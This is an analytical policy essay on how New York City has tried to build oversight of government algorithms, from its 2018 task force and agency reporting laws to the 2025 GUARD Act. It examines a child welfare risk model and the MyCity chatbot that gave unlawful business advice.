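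## How New York City has tried to build an oversight body

Under the AI Act, a European city will answer to a national authority for its high-risk systems. New York City has been trying since 2018 to build its own oversight body. It has had a task force, an algorithms officer and a yearly report. In November 2025 the city council voted for a permanent Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess software before agencies use it. The office was due by June 2026, but as of early October the city appears not to have announced its opening.

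### The task force and the algorithms officer

The council passed its first law on the subject in December 2017, and it became Local Law 49 of 2018 without Mayor Bill de Blasio's signature. The law set up a task force to study the automated systems behind city decisions and suggest how experts could check them for error and bias. According to City & State's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025), the task force took nearly a year to meet in public and 18 months to produce its report.

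*New York City's algorithm task force is fracturing*, a news article from April 2019, reported that some members also complained that the city wasn't being transparent. The law gave officials grounds to withhold information. The closing clause of New York City Council's *Local Law No. 49 of 2018* (2018) limits disclosure that would interfere with police operations, compromise public health or safety, or reveal proprietary information. A member who asked how a purchased program worked could therefore face the same trade-secrecy claims that Brauneis and Goodman faced in their records requests.

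At the task force's suggestion, de Blasio created the post of algorithms management and policy officer in 2019. Under *Executive Order 50* from the New York City Mayor's Office, the officer would advise agencies, follow research on algorithmic tools and report every two years, and a steering committee of senior officials would meet each quarter. Julie Samuels, a task force member who ran the industry group Tech:NYC, told Smart Cities Dive that the post was "an important first step".

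The mayor who created the post did so by executive order, which takes no council vote to issue or undo. Eric Adams took office in January 2022 and cut the post that year. Its duties went to his new Office of Technology and Innovation, which uses algorithms itself and so would be supervising its own work.

In 2023 the technology office published an AI Action Plan with 37 goals. A spokesperson later said the office had "addressed" 35 of them, but City & State could not establish which ones it had finished. Jennifer Gutiérrez, who chaired the council's technology committee, called the plan "words on a page". The office replied that it had convened a panel of experts, issued preliminary guidance and held public listening sessions. None of these steps obliged an agency to change or stop anything.

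### What agencies have to report

Local Law 35 of 2022, which also took effect without a mayor's signature, requires each agency to report every "algorithmic tool" it used in the previous year. The report must include the tool's name and purpose, the type and source of the data it uses, how staff use the results, any vendor's role, and the month the tool came into use. Agencies don't have to report how accurate the tool is or whether anyone has tested it for bias.

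New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) gives these totals:

| Year | Tools reported | Agencies that reported any |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 31 | 11 |
| 2023 | 46 | 14 |
| 2024 | 55 | 13 |
| 2025 | 86 | 19 |

For 2025, 58 agencies took part and 39 of them reported nothing. The health department had the most tools, with 17, followed by the Mayor's Office with 12.

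The technology office breaks the legal definition into three tests, and a tool has to pass all of them:

1. It uses machine learning, artificial intelligence, predictive analytics or a similar method of data analysis.
2. It makes decisions about policies and how to carry them out, or helps people make them.
3. Those decisions materially affect the public's rights, liberties, benefits, safety or interests, including access to city services.

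The first test leaves out rules that people have written by hand, which probably excludes settings like Chicago's 6 mph speeding threshold.

The third test depends on each agency's judgment of its own work, and agencies seem to apply it very differently. In the 2025 report, at least one agency and four mayoral offices listed uses of ChatGPT that ranged from drafting emails to suggesting social media copy, according to City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?*. A draft email seems unlikely to materially affect anyone's rights. The departments of buildings, finance and housing preservation reported no tools. They may have none that qualify, but an agency could also report zero because it read the test narrowly or didn't look.

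The increase from 55 reported tools to 86 therefore doesn't mean that the city added 31 new systems. Part of it comes from the city comptroller's office, which reported for the first time and listed two tools. The police reported three tools in City of New York's *2021 algorithmic tools reporting*, when the city's total was 21, and three again for 2025, when the total was about four times as large. Local Law 35 lets agencies withhold information that would endanger public safety or interfere with an active investigation, but the unchanged number doesn't prove that the police withheld anything.

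The council does not set much of an example either. In 2024 the technology office invited 24 more offices, including the council, to take part, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Local Law 35 reporting on algorithmic tools* (2024), part of an online guide to council hearings. The council is not among the 58 agencies in the 2025 report.

The reports also come late. If an agency began using a tool in January 2025, the public would first read about it in March 2026, 14 months later. The reports can therefore help people find systems that need an audit, but they don't help a council that wants to debate a system before an agency uses it.

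The technology office has improved the form in response to public comments, adding questions about how much autonomy a tool has and how often staff use it. The comments came from four sessions in Queens libraries. Each drew 10 to 30 people, for a total of at most 120 in a city of 8.5 million.

### One entry in the 2025 report

The first entry in the report covers a child welfare model that the Administration for Children's Services has used since May 2018. The agency investigates about 50,000 reports of abuse or neglect a year, and its quality assurance unit has time to review about 3,000 of them while they are still open. The model chooses which ones:

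1. On the tenth day of an investigation, it estimates for each child the likelihood that investigators will substantiate an allegation of physical or sexual abuse within the next 24 months.
2. It gives the whole investigation the score of the child with the highest estimate.
3. It ranks the open investigations, and the unit reviews those at the top.
4. If reviewers find gaps in required paperwork or practice, they ask the field office to correct them.

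A council member could learn a lot from this entry. The cut-off depends on the number of reviewers, so hiring more would lower it. The agency can't cite a vendor's trade secrets as a reason for leaving anything out, because it built the model itself. Neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the scores, so a high score can't prejudice them against a family. In Rotterdam, it was unclear whether the consultants could see the scores. In New York, a high score leads first to a check on the agency's own staff, whereas Amsterdam's model sent applicants to an enforcement department.

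The member could not tell whether the model works. The agency trained it on about 815,000 records and tested it on another 205,000, but the entry does not include the test results. A hypothetical example shows how much remains unknown without them. Suppose 1,000 of the 50,000 investigations involve a child who will suffer substantiated abuse within two years.

| | Random choice | Weak model | Strong model |
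|---|---|---|---|
| Such cases among the 3,000 reviewed | 60 | 120 | 400 |
| Share of reviews that reach such a case | 2% | 4% | 13% |
| Share of all such cases reviewed | 6% | 12% | 40% |

The published entry would be the same in all three columns. A council might gladly pay for the strong model but replace the weak one with random checks and a few more reviewers.

In its entries for two other models, the agency states that it divided the records so that no family appears in both the training data and the test data. It doesn't say this about this model. If one family's records are in both sets, the model can do well in the test partly because it was trained on that family's history, and it will then do worse with new families. The agency may have taken the same precaution without mentioning it, but someone would have to ask the agency to find out.

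The entry also gives little detail about what goes into the score. City & State reports that the tool uses variables correlated with poverty, such as neighbourhood and family size. The entry mentions only administrative data about a family's past and present dealings with the agency, such as earlier investigations and time in foster care. Both descriptions could be true, because the agency's files presumably record addresses and the number of children.

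Family size would matter even if the model never used it as a variable, because of the second step. Suppose each child has a 5 per cent chance of scoring above the cut-off, independently of any brothers and sisters. An investigation with one child then has a 5 per cent chance of a review, and one with four children has

*1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%*

Siblings share much of their history, so the real difference would be smaller. It may also be justified, since more children could come to harm in a case with four children. But this is a choice about which families get extra attention, and the entry does not identify who made it or show how the scores differ by race or neighbourhood.

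Finally, the model predicts what investigators will substantiate, which can differ from whether abuse occurred. As in Rotterdam, the agency's past choices about whom to watch can affect which cases the model learns from. The reviews could also distort later results, because a prediction of abuse turns out to be wrong when a review prevents it. The agency could separate these effects by reviewing a few hundred investigations at random each year and comparing what happened to the children.

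### What the state comptroller found

Tom DiNapoli, the elected comptroller of New York State, has reviewed the city's oversight arrangements twice. His 2023 audit covered January 2019 to November 2022 and sampled four agencies, including the police and the Administration for Children's Services. He found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to governing AI.

City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) describes his follow-up, which found that by April 2026 the city had only partly carried out his recommendations. The city had written definitions of AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI, convened a steering committee and begun to assess the risks of some tools. But it still had no complete inventory of the AI its agencies used, no consistent citywide standards and no formal process for the public to raise concerns. The risk assessments were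 voluntary or consultative, and the city relied on agencies to report their own tools.

The technology office replied that its March report had listed a record number of tools. That is true but does not answer the criticism, because a list can grow every year and still omit the tools that agencies choose not to report.

The follow-up also shows the limits of an auditor who can only recommend changes. DiNapoli is independent of the mayor and had access to four agencies, yet three years later most of the work that would have bound an agency was still undone. In 2025 his office found a similar problem in the state government, which lacked an effective framework for its own use of AI.

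### Three laws for a permanent office

On 25 November 2025 the council passed three bills known together as the GUARD Act (Guaranteeing Unbiased AI Regulation and Disclosure). The bill creating the office passed 48 to 0. intro.nyc's *Local Laws of 2025* (2025) lists all three as law.

| Bill | Became | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 199-A (Gutiérrez) | Local Law 188 | an Office of Algorithmic Accountability that analyses agencies' tools and takes corrective action |
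| 926-A (Menin) | Local Law 193 | basic standards, set by the office, for agencies that build, buy or use AI affecting the public |
| 1024-A (Gutiérrez) | Local Law 195 | a public list of the AI systems the office has assessed before their use |

The first bill is the most important. According to the summary in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024), the office will assess the risks of a tool before an agency uses it, let the public comment on particular tools, receive complaints, and report a summary of its assessments to the council and the mayor. The law would give residents a place to take objections, in addition to the list they got under Local Law 35.

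The bill grew stronger on its way through the council. The original text, New York City Council's *Int. No. 199*, let the office analyse tools, investigate complaints and recommend good practice, but not order corrections. At a hearing in October 2024, Darío Maestro of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a civil liberties group, argued that the office needed more than an advisory role. citymeetings.nyc's *Discussion on the role of the office of algorithmic data integrity* (2024) records that Gutiérrez agreed and that the two discussed letting the office examine code and act against problematic tools. The summary of the final bill includes corrective action but does not define the term, which might mean anything from a letter to an order to switch a system off.

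The technology office had opposed the original bill at the same hearing. Its witness, Alex Foard, said the new office could unintentionally dismantle existing work, including a process for reviewing the risks of AI projects, and would take over some duties of the city's Commission on Human Rights, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Feedback on Introduction 199 office of algorithmic data integrity* (2024). The concern about overlap was fair, since a person who suffers discrimination should not have to guess which office to approach. The objection about existing work looks weaker because the comptroller's follow-up found that those reviews were still voluntary 18 months later.

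The second law turns guidance into binding standards on privacy, fairness and transparency, which the new office will write and agencies will have to follow. An earlier version, which intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 926* (2024) summarises, would have left the standards to the technology department or any other agency the mayor chose. Maestro complained in October 2025 that the bills neither specified the standards nor set criteria for an audit. The office will therefore choose, for example, whether fairness requires equal false positive rates or equal shares of correct flags, probably with less public debate than the bills received. Amsterdam's experience suggests that this choice will decide which systems pass.

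The third law's list will contain only systems that the office has assessed before their use, so it will not be a full register of the city's algorithms. It might never include a system that an agency launched without an assessment, or an older one such as the child welfare model, which has run since 2018. Residents would still have to look for those systems in the annual report.

Progress since the vote has been slow. In March the technology office confirmed the June 2026 deadline to the council. The city's budget included $1.4 million for six employees. In July City Hall told City & State that the work was moving ahead, but by the end of August it had announced nothing more. Before a council hearing on AI companies on 5 October, CBS News' *New York City Council AI hearing on Monday to feature testimony* reported that Gale Brewer, who chairs the committee on government operations, was asking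 how the office the council had mandated was working.

The change of mayor may have contributed to the delay. Zohran Mamdani succeeded Adams in January 2026 and inherited a law he had not proposed. Gutiérrez was optimistic about the people Mamdani had put in charge of technology, among them Rashida Richardson, a civil rights lawyer who has studied AI, and Lisa Gelobter, the chief technology officer. Goodwill from such officials would make the office more useful once it opens, but until then an agency can still launch a tool without anyone assessing it.

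### The chatbot that gave unlawful advice

It took a new mayor to end one of New York City's systems, the MyCity chatbot. The chatbot answered business owners' questions, and some of its answers told them to break the law. The Markup reported this on 29 March 2024, according to the references in the City of New York's *Community Equity Priority Data Profiles* (2025). The same document says that the technology office was continuously improving the chatbot using community feedback.

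In late January 2026, 22 months after The Markup's article, Mamdani called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and promised to get rid of it, which he then did. He presented the bot, which cost $500,000, as an example of the waste behind a $12 billion budget gap. Its cost was about 0.004 per cent of the gap, so the saving can hardly have been the reason for removing it. The bot was a convenient symbol of his predecessor, who had championed new technology.

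Mayor Adams could have ended the chatbot at any time, and technically it was about as easy to stop as a city system can be. Shutting it down would not have disabled other equipment, such as streetlights, and business owners could still ask a person. But nobody outside the mayor's administration had the job of deciding whether the answers were too bad to continue. The city had cut the algorithms officer's post in 2022 and had no formal process for complaints about AI.

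The new office might have caught the problem before the launch with a very cheap test. Suppose a chatbot gives unlawful advice on 5 per cent of questions about business rules. An assessor asks 60 such questions and checks the answers against the law. The chance that the bot gets through without a single unlawful answer is

*0.95⁶⁰ = 4.6%*

so the assessor would almost certainly find at least one. The city could then have kept the bot offline until it passed, and repeated the test every month afterwards. It could also have decided in advance how many bad answers would lead to withdrawal, and the decision would not have had to wait for an election.

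The oversight office might not have had authority over the chatbot. Local Law 35 covers tools that make or assist decisions about policy, and a bot that gives a shopkeeper bad advice arguably does neither. The technology office told the council in 2024 that not all uses of AI count as algorithmic tools. The law on standards seems to fit the chatbot better because it applies to AI that affects the public. The oversight office could settle this by stating early that advice to the public falls within its powers.

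### Independence, powers and speed

The original bill gave the mayor a good deal of control over the office, which the council describes as independent. The head of the technology department would have established it. The mayor would have appointed the director, had the power to remove them, and filled any vacancy within 90 days. This would have made it awkward for the director to announce in 2024 that the mayor's chatbot was telling people to break the law.

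The new office is harder to abolish than the algorithms officer's post was, because a local law created it by amending the city charter. Adams could revoke an executive order by himself, but a mayor would need the council to repeal this law. A mayor can still weaken the office by leaving it unstaffed or underfunded, and the missed deadline shows that the council can do little about that beyond asking questions.

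A separate commission would be better protected. The council could appoint some of the commission's members, as Rotterdam's council appoints its court of audit, and give them fixed terms, a right to see any agency's model and test results, and a budget that the mayor could not cut alone. Members could then criticise a mayor's favourite project without losing their jobs. The argument for such a commission is strong in New York, where every earlier arrangement depended on the administration's cooperation and none survived once City Hall lost interest.

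An outside commission, however, might hear of a project only when an agency was ready to launch it, after the money had been spent and the main choices had become hard to reverse. This happened to Amsterdam's council with Smart Check. An office inside the administration can raise a problem while the designers are still choosing their data. John Paul Farmer, who was chief technology officer under de Blasio, said he would watch whether City Hall empowered the new office and whether the office took part in key decisions and approvals. New York could get some of the benefits of both arrangements by keeping early advice inside the administration and giving the commission the power to audit and suspend tools.

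Formal powers also need staff to use them, as Gutiérrez said when the GUARD Act passed: "You cannot govern technology with wishful thinking. You need people." New York's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers to evaluate hiring software for bias. In December 2025 the state comptroller judged the city's enforcement of the law ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Meanwhile, the city's own agencies did not even have to report whether they had tested their tools for bias.

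Farmer also asked whether reviews would be quick enough for agencies' needs, and whether the process would leave room to try out low-risk tools in a closed setting. He had reason to worry about speed. Six employees who each work 220 days a year have 1,320 working days between them. If they divided that time equally among the 86 tools in the 2025 report, each tool would get about 15 days, with no time left for new tools, complaints or writing the standards. Software that drafts emails should need less time than that, but a model that ranks child abuse investigations would probably need more.

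Suppose the office instead judged 60 of the tools low-risk and gave them 3 days each, and gave the other 26 an average of 35 days:

*60 × 3 + 26 × 35 = 1,090 days*

That would leave 230 days for everything else, which is still tight. The numbers are invented, but the office will have to sort tools by risk in a similar way or agencies will wait in a queue. It could also set a deadline for deciding on low-risk tools and let agencies go ahead if it misses the deadline.

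Waiting has drawbacks for residents too. In *How New York City Can Use Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a brief for the free-market Manhattan Institute, Josh Appel calls for the city to use AI far more widely. He wants models to predict reckless driving, overflowing rubbish and crowding on the subway, so that the city can send staff before a problem grows. He argues that the city has done this before, and his main example is CompStat, a police system introduced in 1994 that tracked crime in each precinct. Murders fell from 1,927 in 1993 to 673 in 2000, though he acknowledges that criminologists still debate how much of the drop was due to CompStat.

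CompStat supports the case for oversight more strongly than Appel suggests. Its data mattered because precinct commanders had to defend their responses to it at weekly meetings, where someone with authority examined the results and asked hard questions. The child welfare model's published entry does not allow anyone to scrutinise it that closely. The risks of Appel's proposals also vary widely. A wrong forecast of overflowing rubbish wastes a truck journey, but a model that predicts illegal vending or homeless encampments could send enforcement officers to the same people repeatedly. A sensible office would approve the rubbish model quickly and spend its time reviewing models that could direct enforcement.

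A state law may be a bigger obstacle than the office to the uses Appel has in mind. According to the Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act*, the law began in 2023 as a bill on transparency and accountability for government algorithms. Legislators added protections for public employees, then repealed the accountability rules before they took effect and extended the job protections to cities. The institute reads the law as barring agencies from giving an automated system any duty that their employees now perform, even if nobody loses a job or pay. If that is right, an agency might be unable to use a harmless scheduling program even if the accountability office approved it in a day, while a model that took over no existing duty could go ahead without any review under state law.
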